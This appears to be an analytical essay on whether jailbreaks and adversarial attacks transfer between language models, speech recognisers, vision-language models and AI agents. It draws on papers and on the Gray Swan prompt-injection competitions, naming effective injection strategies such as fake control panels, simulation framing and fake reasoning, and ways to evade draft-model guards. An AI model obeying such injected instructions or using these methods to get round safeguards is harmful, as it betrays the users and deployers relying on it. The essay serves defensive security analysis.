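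A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that many models can't decode a disguised request, which they must do before they can comply. In an example from the talk, a model misread a request written without vowels and gave an answer useless to an attacker. A cipher may therefore fail to transfer because the second model is worse at decoding, not because it is safer. Researchers could check this by disguising harmless requests in the same way and comparing only models that answer them correctly.

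Angell also described persona prompts as probably the most successful kind of jailbreak. The study's other main finding is that stronger jailbreaks transfer more, so persona prompts might transfer better than ciphers even if both relied equally on shared representations. Comparing persona and cipher prompts that are equally strong on the source model would separate the effect of strength from the effect of shared representations.

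### Weaknesses inherited from a shared base

Many companies build products by fine-tuning an open model released by someone else. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such products inherit the original model's weaknesses. The researchers took eight safety-trained open chat models and made five versions of each by fine-tuning on general instructions, mathematics or programming. They then used each original to build GCG suffixes for 100 harmful requests and tried the suffixes on that model's five versions.

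| Original model | Suffixes built on the original that broke both it and the fine-tuned version | Success of suffixes built directly on the fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 47.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8% | 48.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.0% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 65.0% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 39.6% | 70.2% |

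An attacker with access to only the original model did between a third and just over half as well as one with full access to the fine-tuned version. The middle column includes all suffixes in the denominator, even any that failed on the original model, so it understates the transfer rate.

Fine-tuning often weakens safety training, so these versions might be easy to break with suffixes from any source. To check this, Tan and colleagues also tried suffixes built on unrelated models, which transferred significantly less well than those built on a version's own original. That is good evidence of an inherited weakness, because a target that was merely weak should have been vulnerable to both. However, suffixes built on a group of models did better than those built on the original against versions of Llama 2 7B (40.2%) and slightly better against versions of DeepSeek (19.0%), though they mostly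 did worse elsewhere.

The researchers also tried to predict which jailbreaks would carry over, using only the original model's activations. They trained a linear classifier on the results for four fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and tested it on the fifth. Its accuracy was around 75% or higher with activations from about the fifteenth layer onward, even when the fifth version was the only one fine-tuned on mathematics.

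This accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how often the jailbreaks transferred. If 24% of them did, as in the main experiment, a classifier that always predicted no transfer would be right 76% of the time. But that classifier would be equally accurate at every layer, whereas the real one improved with depth, so the activations probably contain some information about transfer. Tan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves the parts of the model that handle safety mostly intact, so a prompt that gets around them in the original model also works on the fine-tuned one.

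Buying from two companies may therefore give the bank less protection than it expects. If both companies fine-tuned the same open model, a fraudster could download that model, build attacks on it without access to either product, and then try them on both. The bank could look for this risk by asking each company which model it started from.

### Small models as a warning

If jailbreaks transfer from large models to small ones, a small model's replies could give early warning of an attack. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safeguard based on this idea. One or more small models generate several draft replies to each prompt. A separate guard model then takes the prompt and the drafts as input and determines whether to block the prompt before the large model runs.

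Researchers generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts on three large models, using GCG and two other automated methods, and gave them to six small models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. Transfer rates varied widely, but the share of unsafe draft responses from the small models was distributed differently for jailbreaks than for harmless prompts. Several drafts together could therefore help distinguish the two even when a single draft didn't.

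For jailbreaks from GCG and one of the other methods, showing the guard the drafts reduced the share it missed by 32.4% on average compared with showing it only the prompt, and by 17.4% compared with showing it the large model's actual reply. The guard also reached its decision much sooner with the drafts than with the actual reply. It handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly in all three setups. However, the standard deviations of the two reductions were 33% and 45%, which suggests that in some tests the drafts helped very little or even made the guard worse.

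The safeguard can work without any shared weakness. A small model with little safety training might answer the harmful request even without the jailbreak, and its draft would make the request's purpose easier for the guard to detect. To measure how much of the benefit comes from transfer, researchers could also give the small models the requests without the jailbreak and exclude any requests they answer.

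Small models also have their own blind spots. If a cipher is too hard for them to decode, their drafts will probably be harmless nonsense, while the large model may understand the request. An attacker who knows about the safeguard could also search for prompts that jailbreak the large model but get harmless drafts from the small ones. Nakkiran's attack, which fooled one network while keeping ten others correct, shows that such a search can succeed with image classifiers.

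## Speech recognisers and vision-language models that break separately

Researchers could easily break speech recognisers, which turn recordings into text, and vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. But in the first large tests, an attack that broke one model almost never broke another. Later attacks transferred better in both domains, so the early failures to transfer were due as much to how researchers searched for attacks as to the models.

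### Recognisers trained in the same way

An attacker can add quiet noise to a recording so that a speech recogniser transcribes a sentence of the attacker's choice, such as "open the door", while a listener still hears the original words. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems, tested whether such recordings transfer between copies of DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser. They trained nine copies on the same speech with the same settings, changing only the random seed. They built 17,243 attacks from 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly, aiming for 11 target sentences. None made another copy produce the target sentence or even rank it among its ten most likely transcriptions.

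The researchers trained nine more copies with the same random seed, and the attacks still failed to transfer. They attribute this to graphics processors, which introduce small random differences during training. They also built 239,968 attacks with PGD, which pushes further past the source model's decision boundary, and none of those transferred either.

These numbers are less decisive than they look, because all the attacks came from the same 98 recordings. More fundamentally, if the transfer rate is zero even between copies with the same design, data and seed, it can't distinguish closely related recognisers from unrelated ones.

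Part of the reason is that the researchers counted an attack as a success only if the second recogniser produced the chosen sentence. Some attacks did transfer when they chose easier sentences. For a recording of "Mary had a little lamb", the source's second most likely transcription might be "Mary belittled a lamb". When the target was the second most likely transcription, 6.5% of the quieter attacks and 40% of the louder ones transferred. When it was the third, 3% and 31% did. The copies therefore seem to share some weaknesses, although louder noise might have caused some of these small mistakes without any attack.

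### Why a whole sentence is hard to transfer

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of a recogniser that prevent transfer. Nothing they changed in DeepSpeech raised the transfer rate above zero, so they switched to a very small recogniser for the spoken numbers one to nine. They trained five identical copies, measured how often attacks built on one copy made another give the attacker's chosen answer, and repeated this after changing one thing at a time.

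| Change to the small recogniser | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Pictures of handwritten digits instead of recordings | 19% |
| Learned layers instead of a fixed sound-processing step | 60% |
| A convolutional layer instead of a recurrent one, which carries information forward in time | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a character for each short slice | 99% |
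| 30 words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four numbers in each recording instead of one | 4% |

The form of the answer had the largest effect. If each number transferred independently 42% of the time, all four would transfer 0.42⁴ ≈ 3% of the time, which is close to the measured 4%. For a 15-word sentence, the same calculation gives about two in a million. Words in real sentences aren't independent, but the calculation shows how two recognisers could share many weaknesses on single words and still have a transfer rate of zero for whole sentences.

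The design of speech recognisers seems to hinder transfer more than the fact that their input is sound. When the researchers flattened pictures of digits into a single line of numbers and fed them to the speech design, only 19% of attacks transferred. Between ordinary image classifiers of about the same size, also trained on handwritten digits, 100% did, though the two sets of pictures differed in size.

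Models that identify the speaker also give one label per recording, and attacks on them transfer to some extent. *AS2T* (2022) tested 14 such models with attacks that only had to cause any mistake. Attacks built on one model lowered another's accuracy by between less than 1% and 58.6%, depending on the pair.

Abdullah and colleagues concluded that real speech recognisers would probably stay robust to this kind of transfer, because they must handle long sentences and large vocabularies to be useful. They also suggested protecting speaker identification by having a speech recogniser check the words first.

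*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) had already offered another explanation, that the attacks in the 2020 study were overfitted to DeepSpeech. It tested recordings that worked on one version of DeepSpeech, and five out of ten commands transferred to other models. This shows that transfer was possible, though ten commands are too few to give a reliable rate.

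### Recognisers that first learned from unlabelled speech

Many newer recognisers start with self-supervised pretraining, in which a model learns from untranscribed recordings, typically by predicting hidden parts of them. Developers then fine-tune the model on transcribed speech. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) found in *Watch What You Pretrain For* that attacks transfer much better between recognisers trained this way.

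The experiment used 85 attacks, each built on two source models at once, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, with a third model used to choose which version of each attack to keep. The added noise had about a thousandth of the energy of the original recording. The finished recordings were then tested on 12 other recognisers.

| Other recognisers | Match with the attacker's sentence | Word error rate against the true sentence |
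|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained on the same kind of audiobook recordings as the source models | 50% to 81% | 100% |
| Two pretrained on different or additional speech | 20% to 22% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6% to 8% | 63% to 91% |

The middle column is one minus the word error rate, so a score of 50% means roughly that half the words were right, not that half the attacks succeeded. The 2020 study counted only fully correct sentences, so its zero isn't directly comparable with these scores.

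The last column matters more for judging shared weaknesses, because an attack can fail to make a second model produce the attacker's words and still make its transcripts useless. The four recognisers without self-supervised pretraining almost never produced the attacker's words, but they still got most of the true words wrong. Three of them make errors on less than 4% of words in ordinary clear recordings. Random noise this quiet would probably do far less damage, but confirming that would require a test at the same volume.

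Olivier and colleagues then compared versions of Wav2Vec2 with and without pretraining, this time scoring individual characters. Two unrelated sentences match on about 15% to 20% of characters, so only scores above that suggest success. Attacks built on pretrained versions with full fine-tuning scored 25% to 47% on other such versions, but only 7% to 11% on versions without pretraining.

Poor accuracy doesn't explain why attacks worked less well on the versions without pretraining. Those versions were less accurate, but a pretrained version with only ten hours of transcribed speech was about as inaccurate, and attacks from the two larger pretrained models still scored 43% on it.

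But it may explain why they were poor sources. Attacks built on the ten-hour version, which was pretrained, scored only 13% and 6% on the two larger models. The paper calls pretraining necessary in both the source and the target, but the evidence is much stronger for the target.

Transfer also depended on keeping dropout on while building the attacks. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Without it, the attacks broke the source model faster but no longer transferred. Dropout wasn't enough on its own, because attacks built with it still didn't transfer between recognisers without pretraining.

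Olivier and colleagues suggest that more demanding attacks need the two models to share more features in order to transfer. Because speech is redundant, two recognisers can learn to transcribe it from different parts of the signal. A model that has to predict the recording itself must learn almost all of the signal, so two such models will share more features. The researchers didn't measure this overlap, but they tested whether more demanding attacks transfer less. On CIFAR-10 pictures, they tried to control a classifier's first choice of label, then its first two choices in order, and so on. Transfer fell from over 30% to around 10% as they tried to control more choices, while success on the source model stayed above 95%.

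They also tried a very easy attack, which only had to add the word "But" to the start of the transcription, on five recognisers without this kind of pretraining. It transferred 18% of the time on average. Ordinary recognisers therefore share exploitable weaknesses, which the earlier tests missed because their attacks had goals that were too difficult.

### Image jailbreaks that stayed with the attacked model

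A typical vision-language model has three parts: a vision encoder that turns a picture into lists of numbers, a small connector that converts these into a form a language model can use, and the language model itself, which processes the result together with the user's text. Attacks transfer between image classifiers, and some jailbreaks transfer between language models, so one might expect a picture that jailbreaks one vision-language model to jailbreak others.

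Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested this on more than 40 open models, including 18 they built and released. They used gradients to find a single image that would make a model comply with many harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful and useful the replies were.

The search broke all 30 models that the researchers attacked one at a time, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had been through safety training. None of the resulting images worked on any other model, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model.

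The researchers then built pictures against three groups of eight models. On requests not used in the search, each picture broke all eight models in its group but no models outside the group. Breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one. As with the ensembles trained to resist transfer, a low transfer rate gave little protection against a joint attack.

### How alike the models had to be

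Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only between nearly identical models. They took four models with the same encoder, language model and starting connector, and trained three of them on additional data. An image optimised against the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the first model itself.

The attack weakened even when the target was the same model trained further on the same data. An image made to attack the model after one pass through its training data was tested on later versions of that model. After three passes, the score was about 40%, barely above the 30% the model scored without an attack.

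Another version differed only in that its developers had trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model. The picture didn't transfer to this version at all. This version also resisted a picture built on eight very similar models, although attacks built on eight such models broke the other targets almost completely. The connector therefore seems to matter a great deal, which may be why sharing an encoder didn't help.

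Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the search may have had so many possible images to choose from that it could find one that works on the attacked models and no others. A GCG suffix of 20 tokens can take roughly 10¹⁰⁰ forms, whereas their images could take about 10 to the power of 1.9 million.

This can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on image classifiers also have plenty of freedom and often transfer. Changing each of 150,528 values by up to 8 steps in either direction allows about 10 to the power of 185,000 pictures. But a jailbreak has to steer a long reply, which is more demanding than changing one label. As with speech, an attack with a more demanding goal may transfer only between models that have more in common.

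The researchers stress that they don't claim transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and say that a different search might have changed their findings.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* offers an explanation based on where an attack acts. It argues that attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks on its internal activations transfer only if the two models' activations have a similar geometry. The proof uses a network that turns an input x into H activations, φ(x), and adds them up with weights w:

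f(x) = w · φ(x)

Suppose one network has activations φ(x) and output weights w, and a second has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds the same change δ directly to each network's activations, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which can be very different.

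If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack on the first network, then δ's effect on the second network, as a fraction of its effect on the first, has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√H. With H = 4,096 activations, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 1.6%. The attack is as likely to push the second network's output in the wrong direction as in the right one, and it works no better than a random change of the same size, so nothing useful has transferred.

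The paper's experimental results are consistent with this. On ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, attacks on the raw pictures worked almost as well on new networks as on the original ones. Attacks on the activations mostly failed to transfer, with occasional exceptions in the first layer. However, the raw-picture attacks were allowed to change each pixel far more than usual. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit was eight times the usual 8/255.

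*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* treats pictures given to a vision-language model as closer to changes in activations than to ordinary inputs, because they reach the language model as lists of numbers rather than words. To test this, the researchers used GCG to build text suffixes on pairs of models from Prismatic, the suite that supplied most of the models in the earlier image study. They then tried each suffix, with no picture, on 14 other Prismatic models. Success rates for a single suffix ranged from 0% to 100% across models, and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model.

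This is good evidence that vision-language models are not generally resistant to transferred attacks, because text attacks transferred between models from the same suite. It is weaker evidence for the proposed explanation. A picture is an input, and each model processes it with its own encoder and connector. If two vision-language models gave the same answer to every picture and prompt, every image jailbreak would transfer between them, by the paper's own proof.

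Real models learn to give similar answers only on fairly ordinary pictures, and a jailbreak picture may be very unusual. Two connectors can send the language model similar signals for photographs of dogs but very different ones for a strange pattern. This would explain the failures without treating pictures as activations. It also fits the paper's finding that image jailbreaks can transfer when the connectors' outputs are geometrically similar enough, much as similar representations seemed to help text jailbreaks transfer between language models.

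### Image jailbreaks that did transfer

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report that their attack, UltraBreak, transfers well even when built on a single model. They say that earlier attacks overfitted to the source model, and they reduced this by limiting the kinds of images the search could produce and by targeting a reply's meaning instead of its exact wording. The result supports Schaeffer and colleagues' suggestion that tighter constraints might be necessary.

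Cui and colleagues tested six open models, including three generations of Qwen models and one model each from the LLaVA, Kimi and GLM families. They also tested three commercial models: GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They report a higher average success rate on models they hadn't attacked than earlier gradient-based methods achieved, but those methods hardly transferred and were easy to beat. The commercial models are small or old, so the result may not hold for the leading systems of late 2026.

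Comparing success with and without the picture is especially important here, because vision-language models often comply with harmful requests without it. The earlier study reports that some models scored 15% to 30% for harmfulness before any attack, and notes that building a vision-language model can accidentally undo the language model's safety training.

A shared vision encoder might still matter for other kinds of attack. Cui and colleagues mention separate research on small changes to a picture that make a vision-language model misrecognise its contents, rather than jailbreak it. If such a change makes the encoder represent a dented car as undamaged, every model that uses an exact copy of that encoder receives the same false representation, whatever its connector. Transfer between those models would then be evidence of a weakness in the shared encoder, but little evidence about the language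 models behind it.

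## Transfer between AI agents in two red-teaming competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran two large competitions to break AI agents and published the results in 2025 and 2026. People wrote the attacks in these competitions, whereas search algorithms produced most of the attacks on speech recognisers and vision-language models.

The contestants used prompt injection, in which an attacker can give the agent instructions directly, by typing them into the chat as the user, or indirectly, by planting them in something the agent reads. The bank that uses two models to approve claims is exposed to indirect injection because both models read documents that claimants have written.

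### Twenty-two models in 2025

The 2025 competition lasted a month and drew almost 2,000 people. They made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated jobs. In one of these jobs, the agent was a medical clerk that must never reveal another patient's records. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed in every scenario. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

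The organisers then took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes three trends in the resulting transfer matrix. Attacks that had broken robust models tended to break many others. Models from the same developer had similar weaknesses, for example Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Some models, including o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were easy to break with attacks from almost any source. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the results, Zou put the transfer rate at 15% to 50%, depending on the model.

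The organisers saw these rates as a sign of shared vulnerabilities and warned of correlated failures. They also suggested using transferability as a proxy for an attack's strength, which is a different interpretation because a strong attack could break two models that have nothing in particular in common.

The way the organisers replayed multi-message attacks may also have raised the transfer rates. The target model received the conversation up to the source model's last turn, including the source's earlier replies, and continued from there. If the source had already agreed to part of the request, the target seemed to have agreed to it in its own earlier replies.

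### Rerunning 2,679 attacks in 2026

The 2026 competition used only indirect attacks. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of the attack. A program checked the action and a language model scored the reply. 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

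To measure transfer, the organisers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. This gave them 2,679 attacks, which they ran once each on the 13 models, Gemini 3 Pro and a second version of Kimi K2. (The models that can't process images got 2,449 of them.) *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports these results:

| Attacks that had broken | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
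|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% (rerun on the source) | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | At least 12% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had broken the most robust model worked widely, while attacks that had broken a weak model worked mainly on other weak models. Dziemian (2026) concluded in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that an attacker who breaks the most robust model can probably break everything. This is true if the attacker has several such attacks to try, but not if they have only one. One of the other models withstood 56% of the 44 attacks, so at most about 44% of them can have broken every model in the rerun. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for a 44%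 success rate runs from about 30% to 59%.

The zero for Qwen3 VL is less surprising than it looks, because attacks from most sources rarely broke Opus. Of all 2,679 attacks, about 67 (2.5%) succeeded against it. At least 22 of those successes were reruns of Opus's own 44 attacks, and at least 18 came from Sonnet's 150. The other 2,485 attacks therefore succeeded at most about 27 times, or roughly 1% of the time. If the true rate for Qwen's attacks were also 1%, there would be a 6% chance that all 276 failed.

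### One template, nine models

The organisers of both competitions also looked for near-duplicate attacks, using a program to compare the attacks' meanings. They linked attacks that were very similar and treated each linked group as a cluster. The largest cluster in 2026 contained 63 attacks that differed only slightly. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 described the agent's situation as a simulation and included a fake control panel.

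Another cluster of 19 attacks also broke nine models, but in only three scenarios. The other three clusters were smaller and covered five or six models each. In 2025, one template got Gemini 1.5 Flash to break the rules in 58% of scenarios and Llama 3.3 70B to break them in 33%.

People involved in the 2026 study describe these clusters with different degrees of confidence. Dziemian calls the largest one evidence of a structural weakness in how language models process instructions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped with the analysis, writes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such attacks "potentially" exploit shared weaknesses in how the models follow instructions.

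The more careful wording seems right. The clusters are good evidence of exploit transfer, since almost the same text worked on several models from different developers. But they contain only successes, so they don't show how often the same template failed on those nine models or on the other four. One contestant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest cluster, and three others each wrote all of another cluster. Someone who finds a template that works has good reason to try it on every model, and will end up with a cluster that spans many models even if the template fails most of the time.

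Counting successful attacks can therefore overstate how many different weaknesses contestants found. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes the same problem with automated attack tools. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another produced 4,282. After the model was retrained on the larger collection, new attacks succeeded up to 47.5% of the time, compared with up to 27.5% after retraining on the smaller one. The researchers attribute this partly to the tools reusing the same tricks in different words. The test covered only 40 tasks, but the larger collection did worse in three of the four setups they tried.

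### A model with no shared weakness in it

High transfer from robust models and low transfer from weak ones could arise even if no two models had any special connection. Suppose each attack has a strength s, each model has a robustness r, and nothing else matters. Let the probability that an attack works be the logistic function of the difference:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − r))

Under the Rasch model, an attack works half the time when its strength equals the target model's robustness. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses the Rasch model to describe how language models of different ability do on test items of different difficulty.

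In a hypothetical example, a weak model has a robustness of 1, a robust model has a robustness of 4, and attacks of strength 0, 2 and 4 are equally common.

| Strength of attack | 0 | 2 | 4 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the weak model | 27% | 73% | 95% | 65% |
| Success on the robust model | 2% | 12% | 50% | 21% |
| Share of the attacks that broke the weak model | 14% | 37% | 49% | 100% |
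| Share of the attacks that broke the robust model | 3% | 19% | 78% | 100% |

The bottom two rows show a source selection effect. Keeping only the attacks that broke a model selects for stronger attacks, especially if the model is robust. Of the attacks that broke the robust model, 78% have the highest strength, compared with 49% of those that broke the weak one.

The transfer rates follow from these shares. Attacks that broke the robust model break the weak one

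0.03 × 27% + 0.19 × 73% + 0.78 × 95% ≈ 89%

of the time. In the other direction, the same calculation gives 29%. Transfer is therefore much higher from the robust model to the weak one than the reverse, and both rates are higher than the targets' rates for all attacks (65% and 21%). Someone who saw only the transfer matrix might conclude that the two models share a vulnerability, and that attacks on robust models exploit something deeper. Yet the formula contains no term for the pair of models.

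Correcting for the target's baseline removes the asymmetry but not the apparent link. Dividing 89% by 65% and 29% by 21% gives a ratio of about 1.37 in both directions. Both ratios are above 1 simply because an attack that has worked once is probably stronger than average.

Some independent evidence suggests that difficulty is largely common to all models. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that harmful requests ranked similarly in jailbreak difficulty across models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Models also differ widely in robustness, which would make the asymmetry large. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan's newer tests compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

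The strength-and-robustness model doesn't rule out a weakness that all language models share. An attack may be strong because every language model has trouble telling instructions from data, and its "strength" would then be how well it exploits that weakness. But the model does show that neither high transfer nor its asymmetry is evidence of a weakness specific to two language models.

The two models' failures in the example are still correlated. If they were independent, 14% of attacks would break both models, but 19% do, because strong attacks tend to break both and weak ones tend to break neither. A second model therefore gives the bank less protection than the two separate failure rates suggest. But if only attack strength and model robustness mattered, the bank would gain nothing by choosing a second model unlike the first, and should choose the most robust one.

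### What a specific link would look like

To find a weakness specific to two models, researchers could estimate every attack's strength and every model's robustness from the whole matrix, use these to predict each transfer rate, and compare the predictions with the observed rates. If attacks built on each model break the other more often than predicted, the two probably share a weakness that the other models don't.

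The evidence would be especially convincing if the order of the targets reversed from one set of attacks to another. In the formula, the log-odds of success are s − r, so switching from target B to target C changes them by the same amount for every attack. If B is more robust than C, every set of attacks should do worse on B. For example, no choice of strengths and robustness can produce a result where attacks built on A break B 50% of the time and C 30% of the time, while attacks built on D break B 20% of the time and C 40% of the time.

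A slightly more flexible model would not explain a reversal either. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives each test item a second number for how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones, because items vary widely in this. If each attack also had such a number, the gap between B and C could vary from attack to attack, but B would always stay ahead of C. An unusually large gap is therefore weaker evidence of a specific link than a reversal.

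*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* points out that a single run can't distinguish a real mismatch between a model and a test item from chance, so researchers would need to run each attack several times on each model.

The competition results hint at a few specific links but don't establish any conclusively. The similarity between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 is more interesting than a similarity between two weak models would be, because the Claude models were the most robust in that competition and should have resisted attacks from most sources. Showing that they share a weakness, however, would require comparing them with an equally robust model from another developer.

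In 2026, attacks that had broken Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model to work on Claude Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time. This could reflect a weakness that Claude models share, but the attacks that broke Sonnet were also probably among the strongest, because Sonnet was the second most robust of the three Claude models and more robust than most of the other models. Attacks that had broken Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on Opus at most 10% of the time, even though attacks in the competition succeeded about as often against Haiku (1.3%) as against Sonnet (1.0%). This is some evidence against a weakness common to the whole family.

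The reruns on Opus also test whether attack strength and model robustness alone explain the results. If so, every attack would be more likely to succeed on a less robust model than on Opus, and the 44 attacks should break each of the other models at least as often as they break Opus again. They broke Opus again at least 50% of the time, but broke one of the other models only 44% of the time. With 44 attacks, a gap that small could easily be chance. A larger gap would suggest that contestants had fitted their attacks to Opus.

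The results depart from the simple model most clearly when compared by kind of attack rather than by pair of models. Overall, attacks on agents that use tools worked more often (4.82%) than attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen (3.13%), but the reverse was true for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust model, and Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust. The most effective strategies also differed between model families. Fake formatting markers were among the best strategies against both GPT and Claude models, while open models were more vulnerable to some strategies that did not rank high overall. Some of these differences may come from the contestants' choices of what to try on which model.

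### Reused attacks and easy scenarios

In a competition, the "source model" is the model on which a success was recorded, but the contestant may have built the attack on a different one. A contestant could develop an attack on Gemini, try it on Opus and have it counted as an Opus attack. Its later success on Gemini would then look like transfer, although the contestant already knew it worked there. The 2026 organisers removed exact duplicates only within the same model and scenario, so the same text could enter the collection under several source models. Such reuse probably matters most for the robust models, since contestants would try their best attacks on them.

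The 50 most active contestants in 2026 accounted for about 88% of the activity. If one of them favoured a technique that happened to work on certain models, the transfer rates would partly reflect that technique. Recalculating the matrix with one contestant left out at a time would show how much the results depend on any single person.

The collections also contain only successful attacks, and in 2026 the number per source model ranged from 44 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 344 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A target's average over the whole 2026 collection therefore mostly reflects attacks that had succeeded against fairly weak models. The 2025 collection was more balanced, with 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840 (five for each of 22 models in each of 44 scenarios).

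Selection affects the scenarios too. In the main part of the 2026 competition, contestants broke Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios. Those scenarios were probably easier for attackers, for example because the harmful action looked more like a normal part of the job. The easier scenarios, rather than the wording of the attacks, may therefore partly explain why the attacks that broke Opus transferred well. Comparing attacks on different models within the same scenario would remove this effect, but for Opus it would leave very few attacks to compare.

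Attacks failed fairly often when rerun on the model they had originally broken, so a transfer rate has to be compared with the success rate of reruns on that source model. The organisers ran each attack only once per model, and they say several runs would give more reliable results.

The 2026 results are limited evidence about agents in everyday use because ten of the 13 models ran without reasoning, the step-by-step text that many newer models write before they act. With reasoning on, 30% of the transferred attacks succeeded against Kimi K2, compared with 35% with it off. The most successful strategy in the competition was to insert fake reasoning, and the organisers don't know whether it would work as well on models that write their own reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and one version of Kimi K2 had reasoning on, so some differences between models may come from this setting.

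Automated attackers also have a source selection effect. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, and advises caution in comparing models because Shade was trained against Claude models. A model could do well in that test because it is robust or because its weaknesses differ from Claude's.

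## The difference between a shared exploit and a shared weakness to a method

An attacker who has broken one AI agent can send the same text to a second agent, or use the same approach to write new text for it. People often call success either way a shared vulnerability, but the two cases differ in how quickly the attacker can move from one model to the next and how much a patch helps.

### Two probabilities

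Let M be an attack method, such as PGD, GCG or a team of human testers, and let M(A) be the finished attack it produces when someone runs it on model A. Exploit transfer from A to B is the probability that this attack also breaks B:

E(A → B) = Pr(M(A) breaks B, given that M(A) breaks A)

Method susceptibility concerns a fresh attack on B:

S(B, k) = Pr(M breaks B within budget k when run on B)

The budget k might be a number of tries, hours or dollars. A and B have shared method susceptibility if S(A, k) and S(B, k) are both high.

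Without a budget, the second probability means very little, because even a method that rarely works will probably succeed with enough tries. The probability also depends on how broadly the method is defined. "Whatever a skilled person thinks of" covers almost any attack, so many more models will be susceptible to it than to "GCG with 500 steps".

Exploit transfer is a property of a pair of models, while susceptibility to a method is a property of each model separately. Two models can therefore be susceptible to the same method without being alike, because the method may not depend on the ways in which they differ.

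### Four combinations

Either probability can be high while the other is low.

| | A fresh attack on the second model works | A fresh attack on the second model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The finished attack transfers** | Two copies of an image classifier with different starting weights | A classifier whose gradients are useless to the attacker |
| **The finished attack doesn't transfer** | Two vision-language models attacked with jailbreak images | Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 in a July 2026 test |

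The image jailbreaks of 2024 are a clear case of a shared weakness to a method without a shared exploit. The same search method found images that jailbroke every model researchers attacked individually, but an image made for one model almost never worked on another.

One cause of the odd combination in the top right cell is gradient masking, in which a model's input gradients are zero or misleading even though adversarial examples lie close to ordinary inputs.

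Suppose a developer takes a classifier and multiplies the scores for all its labels by 100 before converting them to probabilities. The classifier's answers don't change, because the scores stay in the same order. But if "panda" used to lead by 2, it now leads by 200, and the next label's probability is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss gradient depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the correct label, and that gap is now exactly zero for every label. A direct attack with PGD fails because it has no gradient to follow. An attacker who runs PGD on the original classifier gets normal gradients, and every picture that fools the original also fools the scaled version.

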